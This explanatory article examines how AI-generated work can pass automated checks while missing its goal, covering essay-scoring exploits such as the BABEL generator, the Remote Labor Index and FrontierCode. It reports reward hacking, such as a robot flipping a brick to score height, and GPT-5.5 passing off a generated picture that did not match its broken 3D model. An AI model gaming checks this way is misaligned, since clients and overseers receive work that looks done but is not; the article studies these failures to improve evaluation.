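# Human review of AI-generated work that passes automated checks but misses its goal

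## Passing the checks and missing the goal

People now give AI systems a good deal of work, such as writing code and reports and making illustrations. Much of the output goes through automated checks, which are tests that a machine runs on finished work, before anyone looks at it. A unit test runs a piece of code on a known input and compares the result with the expected one. A format check confirms that a file opens and has the right structure, and a similarity score measures how closely the work matches an example. These checks are easy to repeat, so developers use them to filter what AI systems produce and often to train the systems.

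AI-generated work can pass every automated check and still not meet the needs of the person who asked for it. A project's maintainer, who decides which changes go in, may reject AI-written code that passes all its tests. An illustration may be in the right format even though nobody can tell what it depicts. Somebody then has to review the work, and people disagree about how to do this and how much of it is necessary.

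### Goal, brief and check

The goal is what a person wants the work to achieve. The brief is the written request, which says what the work is for and what it must contain. Someone then turns parts of the brief into an automated check, which is a test that a machine can run.

Some of what a user means is lost at each step from intention to program. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) traces the first loss to the user's words, which are likely to express the intention imperfectly. In the Microsoft Research paper *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) calls the whole difference between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap".

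A constructed example shows both losses. A town council is making an online map for visitors and needs a symbol for bicycle parking. The goal is that a visitor who glances at a phone sees a bicycle and walks the right way. The council writes this brief: "Bicycle icon for the visitor map. Vector file, under 10 kilobytes, two colours." The brief leaves out the glance and the small screen. An engineer then turns it into three checks, which require that the file parse as a vector image (one stored as shapes instead of pixels), be smaller than 10 kilobytes, and contain exactly two colours. The checks also leave out the bicycle, because the engineer had no easy way to test for one.

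An AI system returns a drawing of two circles side by side, joined by a short curved bar, with a straight line running back from each. The file parses, takes up 3 kilobytes and uses dark blue and white. Viewers who have not seen the brief take the drawing for a pair of glasses. This is a false pass, meaning work that passes a check without meeting the intended goal.

Another icon in the same batch is a bicycle that everyone recognises at once, but the drawing software saved the wheels and the frame in different shades of blue that no viewer can tell apart. The check counts three colours and rejects the file. This is a false fail, where a check rejects work that meets the intended goal.

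Both definitions refer to the goal, not the brief, so an icon can comply with every word of the brief and still be a false pass. Lahiri draws a similar distinction for software specifications, which are precise, checkable statements of what a program should do. A sound specification rules out false fails because it rejects no valid program, while a complete one rules out false passes because it rejects every incorrect program. Lahiri also notes that only the user can settle whether a specification is sound and complete, because the intention it must match exists only in the user's mind.

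### What the pass rate leaves out

Suppose the system produces 100 icons, and people then look at all of them, including the rejected ones. As before, the numbers are made up.

| | Meets the goal | Misses the goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the checks | 36 | 44 (false passes) | 80 |
| Fails the checks | 4 (false fails) | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The pass rate is 80%. But the council receives only the 80 icons that passed, and 36 of those are any use, which is 45%. Statisticians call this second figure precision. It depends on three quantities: the share of all work that is good (*g*), the share of good work that passes (*s*) and the share of bad work that passes (*f*). The share of passing work that is good is then

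*gs* / (*gs* + (1 − *g*)*f*).

In the table *g* is 0.4, *s* is 0.9 and *f* is about 0.73, which gives 0.36 / 0.80, or 45%.

If the council switches to a weaker system, only 10 icons in 100 might be good. If the checks still pass the same proportions of good and bad icons, 9 good icons and 66 bad ones pass. The pass rate falls only from 80% to 75%, but the share of passing icons that are good falls from 45% to 12%.

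Nobody can work this out from the checks alone, because people had to look at the icons to split them between the two columns. The four false fails are the easiest to overlook, because few organisations have a reason to open work that has already failed a check.

### Why checks and goals come apart

Often the check covers only part of the goal, as with an icon check that ignores what the icon depicts. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives the example of software documentation, which is ordinary prose whose quality programmers cannot easily test. Experts can miss such gaps. Lahiri describes a specification that the language model GPT-4 wrote for a program to find the elements that two lists share. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists and allowed no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty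 list satisfies it, because it never requires the result to include the shared elements. Automated testing with altered outputs revealed the gap.

Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, use the term "proxy displacement" for the general habit of treating a convenient measure as a valid measure of something more complex, without evidence that it is one. They identify it as one of three recurring failures in 28 deployments of AI in fields such as education, healthcare and software. A collection of documented failures cannot show how common the habit is, but it does show that the habit occurs outside programming.

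A false pass can also start with an ambiguous request. Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one programmer would keep a single copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4. Another would drop every number that occurs more than once and return 1, 3, 4. Someone has to ask the user which result they want. Stricter testing does not help here, because a tester who works from the same request may well choose the same wrong reading and pass the wrong program.

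Training can produce a different kind of failure, because developers often reward an AI system for scoring well on a check, and the system can learn to exploit the check's gaps as well as do the task. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post from the AI company DeepMind, defines its subject as behaviour that meets the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of DeepMind's cases, summarised in course slides from the University of Illinois, programmers wanted a system to stack a red brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's bottom face. The system learned to flip the red brick upside down. Similarly, training an icon generator only on the council's three checks would give it no added reward for drawing a bicycle, because a blue square on white would already earn the full reward.

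This last cause also undermines the usual evidence that a check works. Developers measure a check's accuracy on ordinary work, and the figure may not hold for work that someone, or some training process, has shaped to pass. *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (2025) reports that a grading system called ACTA had an F1 score of 0.98 on real answers. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1. On artificial answers written to game it, ACTA marked 6%, 19% or 44% as correct, depending on the strategy.

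### The case of machine-scored essays

Exam boards faced these problems well before large language models. Ellis Page, who developed automated essay scoring in the 1960s, openly acknowledged that it relied on measurable stand-ins for the qualities teachers care about. He called such a quality, like an apt choice of words, a "trin", and its stand-in, like the proportion of uncommon words, a "prox".

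The best-documented successor is e-rater, a program from Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation that runs the GRE, a graduate school admissions exam. E-rater measures features of a text, such as grammatical errors, word length, vocabulary rarity and sentence variety, and combines them in a weighted sum. ETS sets the weights using large sets of student essays that human readers have scored, so that the total comes close to the readers' scores.

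The organisation's own researchers tested this weakness early. In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) had experts write essays meant to earn higher or lower scores than they deserved. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) report in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* that the experts found it easier to raise a score than to lower it, and that at the time repeating the same paragraphs many times could raise it.

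In 2014, Les Perelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and three undergraduates built the BABEL Generator, a program that takes up to three keywords and returns a nonsense essay full of long and rare words. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) reports the scores of 38 such essays on ETS's paid practice site for the GRE. Sixteen received a 6, the highest score. One of these stated that "theater is the most fundamental amygdala of humanity". Length helped, and fourteen of the sixteen were between 950 and 999 words long. Perelman reached that length by shuffling together the paragraphs of two essays.

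Perelman is a committed critic of machine scoring and designed the generator around e-rater's published features, but ETS researchers confirmed the weakness on a far larger scale. Cahill and colleagues ran 106,239 BABEL essays through the 2014 version of e-rater. Most scored 4 or 5, and none triggered e-rater's warnings for suspicious texts. A 2016 version with added features for coherence and grammaticality gave somewhat lower scores, which the researchers still considered much too high. In their explanation, the essays had many measurable marks of good writing, such as correct spelling, transition words and sophisticated vocabulary, and a weighted sum of such marks is high whether or not the text means anything.

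A nonsense essay would probably not have kept its e-rater score on a real GRE. When e-rater and a human rater differ widely, ETS sends the essay to more human raters and usually discards the e-rater score. The case is therefore evidence about automated checks used without human review.

ETS responded by training a detector on BABEL essays. It identified every BABEL essay in a test set and flagged fewer than 100 of 434,656 essays by real candidates. Human raters had already put nearly all of those flagged essays at the bottom of the scale or declared them unscorable. Perelman answered that the detector addresses a problem that doesn't exist, since no candidate can run the generator in an exam room. Candidates can still memorise long words and stock passages, however. He cites ETS research in which e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China more than half a point higher on average than human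 raters did. Memorised text from coaching schools is one possible explanation. Cahill and colleagues concede part of this and describe the detector as addressing a single strategy.

Essay scoring also produces false fails, though they are harder to prove. Perelman relates that Mark Shermis, an advocate of the technology, ran the 271-word Gettysburg Address through several early programs and that it earned only 2s and 3s. Automated scoring is now in dispute in Texas, where the education agency built a scoring engine from 3,000 human-scored answers and, as The Texas Tribune (2024) reported, planned to have people rescore a quarter of the written answers in its state tests. The Dallas Morning News (2025), in *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*, found that 35% of the 5,420 tests the Dallas school district sent for human rescoring came back with higher marks. But the district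 chose which tests to send, and the rules did not allow marks to go down. A Texas judge also said that a rescore shows whether the machine's score matched the person's, not necessarily which score was right.

Newer scorers that use large language models resist some of the methods that raised marks on older ones. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested one on short answers about situations at work and in study. With an earlier type of scorer, pasting in a second copy of the same answer had raised marks by an average of 0.93 points on a scale of 1 to 6. With the newer system, doing this lowered the average from 3.11 to 2.82 on a scale of 1 to 5, and off-topic answers lost many marks. Adding one stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental still raised the average to 3.28. Walsh and Ivan work for the testing company whose product they examined.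 They also used a fixed set of alterations, which are easier for a scorer to resist than the efforts of a candidate, or an AI system in training, that keeps trying until something works.

### Three views of what to do

A human reviewer can judge the icon holistically or against a rubric. In a holistic review, the reviewer gives one verdict on the whole work from the user's standpoint, such as whether the symbol would get a visitor to the bicycle stands. With a rubric, the reviewer scores each item on a list of written criteria separately, such as whether both wheels are visible and whether the frame is distinct at small size. An organisation can also give either task to an automated judge, an AI model that does the review instead of a human.

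Some argue that people should judge the work as a whole, because any list of criteria leaves out part of the goal, as the automated check did. Others want reviewers' standards turned into written criteria, so that different reviewers apply the same ones and the maker of the work can see what went wrong. A third group wants to rely less on human review, using stronger checks, mathematical proof or automated judges instead. Lahiri takes this view, arguing that AI systems already generate code faster than people can review it.

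## The case for people judging the whole work

The person who commissions a piece of work decides whether it is good enough. Supporters of holistic review argue that the client, the maker and the reviewer therefore share the goal of getting the work accepted, and that a passed test or a high score on one criterion is only evidence that the client will accept it. On this view, a reviewer who takes the client's place and asks whether to accept the work is judging the goal itself.

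A list of criteria also has to be written before the work arrives, so it covers only the faults somebody foresaw. If the council's engineer had added a check for two wheels, the bicycle icon that looks like a pair of glasses would have passed that too, because it has two circles. Nobody thinks to write "must not look like glasses" in a specification, but a person who glances at the icon rejects it without needing the rule.

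Other faults appear only when someone looks at several parts together. Each picture of a house may be fine on its own while the roof changes shape from one picture to the next. A reviewer can also weigh a fault by its consequences, and forgive an uneven line on a map but not an unreadable street name. A sum of separate scores accounts for consequences only if someone has set the right weights in advance, and even then nonsense can score high, as the BABEL essays did on e-rater.

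### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) applies this view to freelance commissions. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI released the index in October 2025. It is a benchmark, a fixed set of 240 projects for comparing AI systems. Each project has a brief, input files, and a reference work that a human professional made for the same brief. Clients had paid for most of the reference works, so those works had already met the standard that matters on this view.

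The projects fall into 23 of the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a platform where clients hire freelancers. They include animations, 3D models, floor plans, logos, music and web games. The professionals reported spending an average of 28.9 hours on each project, with a median of 11.5 hours, and the average price was about $630. The researchers recruited 358 freelancers and bought samples of their past work at an average of $41 per sample. They also gathered a smaller number of projects from other sources and dropped those with incomplete materials or unsuitable formats from the full collection.

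The researchers excluded physical labour, which an AI system could not do, and jobs that depend on teamwork or conversation with the client. They also excluded work that takes time to prove itself, such as improving a website's position in search results, and work that reviewers could not inspect in a web browser. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) consider the browser restriction the most notable, since it limits the index largely to work that people can judge by eye or ear. Such work suits holistic review because people quickly see, for example, that an animation is clumsy. But they can't see by looking at a website that its database will lose records under heavy use, so good results on the index are weak evidence about how well people would judge code in the same way.

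### Why the researchers dropped rubrics

The researchers first tried scoring each project against its own detailed rubric, but found that the rubrics often failed to capture whether the project was complete. This problem was worst where quality is hard to specify, as in design, because work could satisfy the rubric and still fall below professional standards.

One of the index's published briefs shows how this can happen. A client wants three design options for an existing bathroom. For each option, the designer must supply at least three renders (computer-generated pictures), including one from above, and every render must be at least 1,200 pixels along its longer edge. The client also wants a board of materials and the 3D source file. Anyone could turn these requirements into rubric items, and a machine could test several. But three ugly, badly proportioned bathrooms could still get full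 marks. Adding the item "looks professional" would help, but to score it, a reviewer would have to judge the design as a whole.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (July 2026) describes what OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered for the same brief. It supplied a 3D model and an attractive picture of the bathroom, so it would have satisfied a rubric item for each. But it had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures. Anyone who opened both files could see that the picture did not show the model. A rubric could now include a rule against this, but before people had seen it happen, the rubric's author would have had to imagine the trick.

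Mazeika and colleagues give no figures for their trial of rubrics, such as how many projects they scored or how often the rubric score differed from the overall verdict. Their account is one team's experience, and better rubrics might have worked better. OpenAI made a similar choice to judge the whole work in GDPval, a benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, in which experts compare an AI system's work with a person's and say which they prefer. APEX-Agents, a benchmark of tasks from banking, consulting and law, instead uses rubrics of separate facts, and an AI model checks each one. Brand and Burnham find that reasonable for questions with fairly objective answers. The case against rubrics is stronger for a bathroom design than for a question about whether a data breach involved personal data.

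### How a review works

Before judging anything, reviewers study instructional videos and documents that warn them about common faults in AI-generated work. For example, a system may deliver a pixel image when the client needs vector graphics, put unreadable text in a picture, or make the same object look different from one file to the next.

The training also requires reviewers to judge the work as a reasonable client would, regardless of their own taste. For example, a reviewer who dislikes Halloween decorations should still accept a good Halloween advert if the client ordered one.

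The reference work shows the quality the original client accepted, including any faults. The researchers call this allowance the "zone of acceptable error". If the freelancer's video has a slightly rough transition or lacks a minor component, the reviewer must not mark the AI system down for a similar flaw.

A reviewer then reads the brief and studies the reference work before opening the AI system's files. The review takes place in a web-based viewer that displays dozens of file types, so that an evaluator can inspect a 3D model, a spreadsheet and a video in one place. The reviewer examines individual files until confident of a verdict, with a limit of about 20 minutes. On finding a flaw that makes the work unusable, the reviewer stops and fails the project. Otherwise the reviewer compares the two pieces and gives one of three scores, with a written reason:

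1. A reasonable client would refuse the work, because it satisfies the brief less well than the reference work or is of significantly lower quality.
2. The work satisfies the brief as well as the reference work does, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. The work meets the standard for a 2 and is better overall than the reference work.

Three reviewers judge each project independently, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that receive a 2 or a 3. It is usually described as the share of work "at least as good as" the human's, but the scale is a little more lenient. Work that satisfies the brief but is slightly less polished than the reference seems to earn a 2, since only significantly lower quality leads to a 1.

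The researchers revised these instructions and checked the reviewers' work until agreement on a random subset of projects reached at least 85%. Agreement was 94.4% with the final version, but high agreement is easier to reach when nearly all the work fails.

The researchers also checked the reviewers' decisions for mistakes. They inspected every success themselves to catch work that reviewers had wrongly accepted, which was feasible because there were so few successes. To catch wrong rejections, two of the researchers judged one AI system's work on 50 randomly chosen projects. They found no case in which the reviewers had wrongly preferred the human's work.

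Reviewers may still make mistakes even though none appeared in 50 cases. If they wrongly rejected 5.8% of the work, the chance of finding no errors in 50 cases would be 0.942<sup>50</sup>, or about 5%, so the researchers put the rate at no more than 5.8%, with 95% confidence. That limit is high compared with the scores at launch, when the best system succeeded on 6 projects and failed on 234. If reviewers had been wrong about 5.8% of those failures, another 13 or 14 projects would have been acceptable, and the system's true success rate would have been about 8% instead of 2.5%.

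### What the reviewers found wrong

The written reasons allowed the researchers to group the faults behind the rejections. Their analysis covers roughly 400 evaluations from 2025.

| Fault | Share of AI deliverables | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings made of basic shapes, robotic voice-overs |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% | A video of 8 seconds where the client wanted 8 minutes |
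| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% | Empty files, wrong formats |
| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | A house that looks different in each 3D view |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one piece of work can have several faults. They may still be too low, since reviewers stop once they find a fatal flaw. For example, a reviewer who can't open a file can't judge the drawing in it.

Simple automated checks could have caught some of these faults, since they can detect an empty file or measure the length of a video. Running them first would have spared the reviewers some work. The researchers do not report how many pieces had only faults that such checks could catch.

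The largest category is much harder to test for. Reviewers rejected web games that worked but had amateurish graphics, and a check that only ran the games would have passed them. They also rejected floor plans that did not match the client's sketches. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to the systems' inability to check and correct their own work, especially work they would have to look at or interact with, such as a building design or a game.

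### Results since October 2025

The first test covered six AI agents, systems that carry out a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser or a drawing program. Manus had the highest automation rate, at 2.5%, and the others scored between 0.8% and 2.1%. Manus's successes were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or about 1.2%, so it did better on the cheaper projects.

Most of the successes were on creative tasks. Agents made sound effects for a retro video game, separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment and designed logos. Manus made two Halloween Facebook adverts that combined a client's recipe photographs with the wording of a discount offer. Agents also did well at writing reports and coding interactive charts.

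With so few successes, the automation rate barely separated the systems. Manus was one project ahead of the two systems tied for second. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the public leaderboard, gives no confidence interval for the rate. To measure smaller differences, the researchers also had reviewers compare two AI systems' attempts at the same project and say which came closer to an acceptable result. They converted these choices into Elo scores, with the human professionals' score fixed at 1,000. A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one that reviewers will prefer the higher-rated system's attempt. Manus scored 509 and the lowest-ranked agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 411, which gives Manus odds of about 1.8 to one. Reviewers who judge the whole work can therefore detect progress even among attempts that no client would accept.

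The automation rate has since risen quickly. The last column of this table converts each rate into a number of projects out of 240.

| Date | Best system | Automation rate | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Press reports gave a slightly higher figure for July. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* put Anthropic's Fable 5 model at 16.1%. Reviewers had judged its work on only 218 projects, 35 of them successes, when the US government restricted access to the model. Even if it had failed all the remaining projects, it would have reached 14.6%. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI both list 15.8%, without explaining the difference.

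The November figure comes from *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen that cites the leaderboard of 10 November. It lists Claude Opus 5.5 (21.3%), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (20.8%), Claude Fable 5.1 (17.9%) and Google's Gemini 4 Argon (17.1%) behind Fable 5.2. Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) gives the same scores for the top three and attributes them to comparisons that Anthropic published alongside the new model on 9 November.

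Better models probably explain only part of the rise, because the agents' working conditions also changed. In the first test, the researchers' own computer-use setup gave agents an hour by default, and no system could spend more than $30 per project. By July 2026, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a budget of $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. A second AI agent also criticised each draft as a demanding client might, and the first revised it until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety found that this review improved the results but did not publish scores without it. Brand and Burnham note that Claude Opus 4.5 already had much more time and software than the first agents and still scored only about 4%, so more generous conditions alone are unlikely to explain the later scores.

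### The cost of human review

A review took 11.4 minutes on average in 2025. At that speed, three reviews for each of 240 projects would take about 137 hours per AI system. This is an upper estimate, because a third review is unnecessary when the first two agree. Two reviews per project would take about 91 hours. These totals exclude the comparisons between pairs of AI systems, which took 17.4 minutes each.

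Three reviews take about 34 minutes, which is 2% of the time a professional spent on an average project. A client deciding between an AI system and a freelancer may find this cheap. But the AI systems in the first test produced a piece of work for only $2.34 on average, so at any wage above about $4 an hour, the three reviews cost more than the work itself. Scale AI acknowledges that manual evaluation is slow and expensive, and that this makes it hard to test new systems often.

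Mazeika and colleagues reply that holistic review is quick for trained people, because a reviewer can go straight to a serious problem without working through a long rubric. This is a good argument against having people score rubrics by hand, but not against having a machine score them. The Center has also tried an automated judge, which accepted between two and three times as much of the newest systems' work as people did.

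The researchers say that reviewers could often finish early because the errors were glaring, and they expect reviews to take longer as the systems improve. If every review took the full 20 minutes, three reviews of each of the 240 projects would take 240 hours. Auditing the successes would also take much more work. In 2025 all the tested systems together had 27 successes, counting one model that the researchers tested in two setups. At a success rate of 41.3%, a single system has about 99. The Center's July 2026 announcement does not mention whether anyone still audits them all.

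### Verdicts without published criteria

A maker whose work gets a score of 1 learns that it failed, but had no list of requirements to check beforehand except the brief. Three reviewers may also reject the same video for three different reasons, and the vote will count as unanimous. If the maker then fixes the fault one reviewer described, the other two may still reject the work.

The researchers' remedy is to require a written reason for every score. This gives the maker something to correct, and the reasons from hundreds of reviews were the source of the pattern of faults in the table above. But a reason written after the verdict does not commit the next reviewer to the same standard. The shared training does this to some extent, partly through written rules such as the warning about pixel images in place of vector graphics. The index thus uses general written guidance but leaves the verdict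 on each project to the reviewer.

### Dependence on one reference work

Each project has only one reference work, made by one professional in one style. A logo brief has many good answers, and reviewers who have just studied one of them may mark down a different but equally good design. The standard may also vary between projects, because some freelancers do better work than others.

Several parts of the protocol reduce this risk. Reviewers judge whether a client would accept the work, so it does not have to resemble the reference, and they can give a 3 to work that surpasses it. The researchers kept only reference works that a reasonable client would accept, and the freelancers they recruited had done 89 previous jobs on average. For fewer than 20 projects, the viewer also shows reviewers a short note with instructions, such as to ignore features that the freelancer added but the brief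 does not mention.

No experiment has shown how well these measures work. The researchers could have given a second group of reviewers a different professional's work for the same briefs and counted how many verdicts changed, but they report no such test. But without a reference, reviewers would need to know on their own what a professional in each of the 23 categories normally delivers.

### Reviewers in place of the client

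The argument for judging the whole work is based on whether the person who commissioned it would accept it. In the index, trained reviewers predict what a reasonable client would do. The person who commissioned the work takes no part, and the researchers do not compare the reviewers' predictions with real clients' decisions.

Brand and Burnham raise this objection about both the index and GDPval, saying that little is known about what leads experts to judge as a paying customer would instead of by superficial features. For the index, they cite only the general instruction to take a reasonable client's perspective and overlook the training described in the paper's appendix. That training partly answers the objection, but the appendix shows only what the researchers told the reviewers to do.

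A reviewer who looked only at GPT-5.5's bathroom picture might have accepted it, leaving the client to discover the useless 3D model later. The Center says that catching the fake requires opening the 3D project, and that a proper review requires the right professional software. But the 2025 protocol has reviewers inspect files in a web viewer, which has only limited support for some complex Photoshop layers. A client who opened such a file in Photoshop could find faults that the reviewer could not have seen.

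Real clients also talk to the people they hire. Brand and Burnham point out that the agents in these benchmarks receive one set of instructions and deliver once. The index's standard prompt includes an instruction not to ask questions. Some of the rejected work might have been acceptable after one round of corrections, so a low automation rate does not mean that the rest was useless to a client willing to send it back.

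Even a real client can accept work too early. A floor plan with one wrong measurement may satisfy everyone until the builder uses it. Supporters of holistic review can answer that the goal is work that a fully informed client would accept. This preserves the principle, but a reviewer with 20 minutes can only estimate what such a client would decide, and for some work a calculation or a test will give a better estimate than looking the work over.

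The standard also depends on whose needs the reviewer has in mind. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models, including Fable 5.2, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work and found that none met the organisation's standard for its employees. Yet reviewers had judged Fable 5.2 equal to or better than the professional on 41.3% of the index's projects. The two results are compatible because Epoch AI used different tasks and held the work to its standard for employees, while the index's reviewers judged whether a client would accept a single finished commission.

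## The case for written criteria

Supporters of rubrics complain mainly that holistic review leaves the standard in the reviewer's head. Nobody can check it for mistakes or find out whether the reviewer applied it the same way last month, and new reviewers have to learn it by imitation. Unwritten standards also can't be compared. Someone could find out how the Remote Labor Index's standard differs from Epoch AI's standard for its employees only if the people who apply them have written them down.

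An organisation that receives thousands of pieces of work a week can't ask the few people who know what good work looks like to review each one. Once those people have written down their criteria, other people, and sometimes machines, can apply them.

Supporters of written criteria claim that experienced reviewers can write down far more of their standards than they usually do, even if some parts can't be put into words, given enough time and a chance to test the result. Mazeika and colleagues dropped rubrics from the index because poor work could satisfy them, but a supporter would ask how much effort had gone into those rubrics. FrontierCode, a benchmark for AI coding agents, is an example of a large effort to write such criteria.

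### How maintainers wrote the FrontierCode criteria

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 programming tasks that more than 20 maintainers built from 36 open-source projects. The maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task and wrote the criteria themselves. Cognition, which owns the benchmark, has a commercial interest in the results because it sells a coding agent called Devin and trains its own coding models.

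The agent receives the project's guidelines on testing, formatting and style, and a short task description, about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, an earlier benchmark. It has to infer the rest, as a new human contributor would, and submit a patch (a proposed change to the code). The criteria combine several kinds of check.

| Question about the patch | How FrontierCode answers it |
|---|---|
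| Does it solve the problem? | Runs tests that the maintainer supplied |
| Does it build, follow the formatting rules and leave other features working? | Runs commands in the project, which must finish without an error |
| Do the agent's own tests detect the fault? | Runs them on the original code, where they must fail |
| Does it change only what it has to? | Compares the files and the number of lines changed with set limits, sometimes with a language model's help |
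| Does the code follow the project's conventions, and is it readable? | Has a language model grade the patch against a written instruction |

Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* uses only tests to grade patches. A patch succeeds if it passes the new tests, which failed on the original code, and still passes the old ones. A patch can do this while rewriting much of the project in a style its maintainer strongly dislikes.

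Fixed tests can also wrongly fail a good patch, for example because it gives a function a different name from the one used in the test. For open-ended tasks, FrontierCode uses a language model to adapt the test to the patch before running it. This allows for more than one valid solution, but the model could weaken the test if it changes more than names and wording.

One of the published tasks shows how specific the criteria are. The agent must add a function called LOG_WARNING to a C++ project and use it wherever the program prints a warning. When a warning ran over several lines, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and wrote the others directly to the error stream, the channel for error messages. A user would see the same text either way, but the patch fails because one criterion requires the whole message to go through the function. Lu and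 colleagues explain that if a programmer later changed where LOG_WARNING writes, the two parts of the message would go to different places.

A maintainer judging this patch as a whole might have rejected it as clumsy. When the rule is written down, other programmers can argue about it, and some would say that such a fault deserves a request for a small correction rather than a rejection. The agent doesn't benefit from the written rule, because it doesn't see the rubric before it submits the patch.

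### How Cognition tested the criteria

Each author first had to justify every item in the rubric. The author then looked for false passes by acting as a lazy or hostile programmer and trying to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong or incomplete patch, while Devin searched for more loopholes. To find false fails, the author wrote a correct solution that differed from the reference work and checked that the rubric accepted it. The author also wrote four solutions of different quality to confirm that their scores spread out between 0 and 100%.

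An experienced colleague and a Cognition researcher then reviewed the task, often sending it back several times. Researchers solved a random subset of the tasks themselves to check whether the instructions were clear and the grading was fair.

Cognition's best-known claim about the outcome is that FrontierCode, its own product, has a false-pass rate 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's. If 20% of the wrong patches passed on SWE-Bench Pro, fewer than 4% would pass on FrontierCode. At the top of their post, Lu and colleagues use the 81% figure for false passes in comparison with SWE-Bench Pro, but further down they use it for all misclassifications, including false fails, in comparison with "other leading benchmarks". They base the figure on an analysis of agents' trajectories, the records of what each agent did, but they don't say in the text how many trajectories they analyzed or who decided which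 patches were wrong.

Lu and colleagues also say that the maintainers would approve any patch that satisfies the criteria. They could have tested this by giving maintainers a mix of passing and failing patches without the scores, but they report no such trial. Outsiders can't easily run one or check the written criteria themselves, because Cognition keeps the tasks private to keep them out of training data. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a page describing a revised version, labels the benchmark "Not enough info".

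### The blocker rule

FrontierCode's authors mark each item as a blocker or a non-blocker. Blockers are faults for which a maintainer would refuse the patch, such as a wrong result, poor performance or changes to unrelated files. Non-blockers cover matters such as style and readability that would not necessarily stop a merge. A patch passes if it meets every blocker. Its score is a weighted sum of the items it meets, or zero if it misses any blocker:

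score = *B* × (*w*<sub>1</sub>*s*<sub>1</sub> + … + *w*<sub>n</sub>*s*<sub>n</sub>) / (*w*<sub>1</sub> + … + *w*<sub>n</sub>).

Here *w* is the weight of an item, and *s* is 1 if the work meets the item and 0 if it doesn't. *B* is 1 if the work meets all the blockers and 0 otherwise.

The town council's icons show why *B* matters. Suppose the council writes the rubric below, with made-up weights, and uses it on the drawing that looks like glasses and on a recognisable but rough bicycle.

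| Criterion | Weight | "Glasses" | Rough bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewers who have not seen the brief call it a bicycle (blocker) | 5 | No | Yes |
| Every line is visible at phone size | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| The lines are as thick as those of the other map symbols | 4 | Yes | No |
| The curves are smooth | 3 | Yes | No |
| The drawing is centred | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| It has a clear margin | 2 | Yes | Yes |
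| **Plain weighted average** | | **75%** | **65%** |
| **Score with the blocker rule** | | **0%** | **65%** |

With a pass mark of 70%, the glasses pass and the bicycle fails if scores are simply averaged. Under the blocker rule, the glasses score zero. The bicycle passes, and the maker can see from its 65% score that it could still be improved.

The council could get the same result by giving the first item more weight, but this can work for at most three items in a task. Work that misses an item with a share *v* of the total weight can still score 1 − *v*, so with a pass mark of 70%, missing an item guarantees failure only if its share is above 30%. A programming task may well have more than three faults that would each make a patch unacceptable, and no set of weights can then replace the blocker rule.

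Blockers can reject good work, because one mistaken "no" is enough to fail a patch. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 4% of the items that a patch meets, and the errors are independent. A patch that meets all ten blockers then passes with probability 0.96<sup>10</sup>, or about 66%. With fourteen blockers, the probability falls to 56%. Tests that give the same answer every time may do better, but a language model grading against a written instruction will make some mistakes.

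The data company Mercor faced a similar trade-off when it decided to give a score of zero to "scattergunned" answers, which hedge across several possibilities. Mercor (2026) reports that a judge told to look for hedging caught far more of it, but its false-fail rate rose from 5.3% to 8.0%. The strictest option is to make every item a blocker, so that an answer must meet the whole rubric to pass. In Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, a benchmark of 124 sets of questions about large programs, the top models pass about 30% of the tasks under that rule.

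### Scores at launch and in version 2.0

Cognition ran each model five times on every task at each available level of reasoning effort and reported the average score at the model's best level. On the 50 hardest tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 led in June 2026 with 13.4%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with 6.3% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with 4.7%. Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on the hardest 100 tasks and 51.8% on all 150. Kimi K2.6, the best open-source model, scored 3.8%, 16% and 37% on the same three sets.

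Version 1.1 also scored a run zero if the agent had looked up the solution online. On 27 October 2026 Cognition released a harder successor, which has since replaced it on the public leaderboard. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) compares eight models' scores on the two versions.

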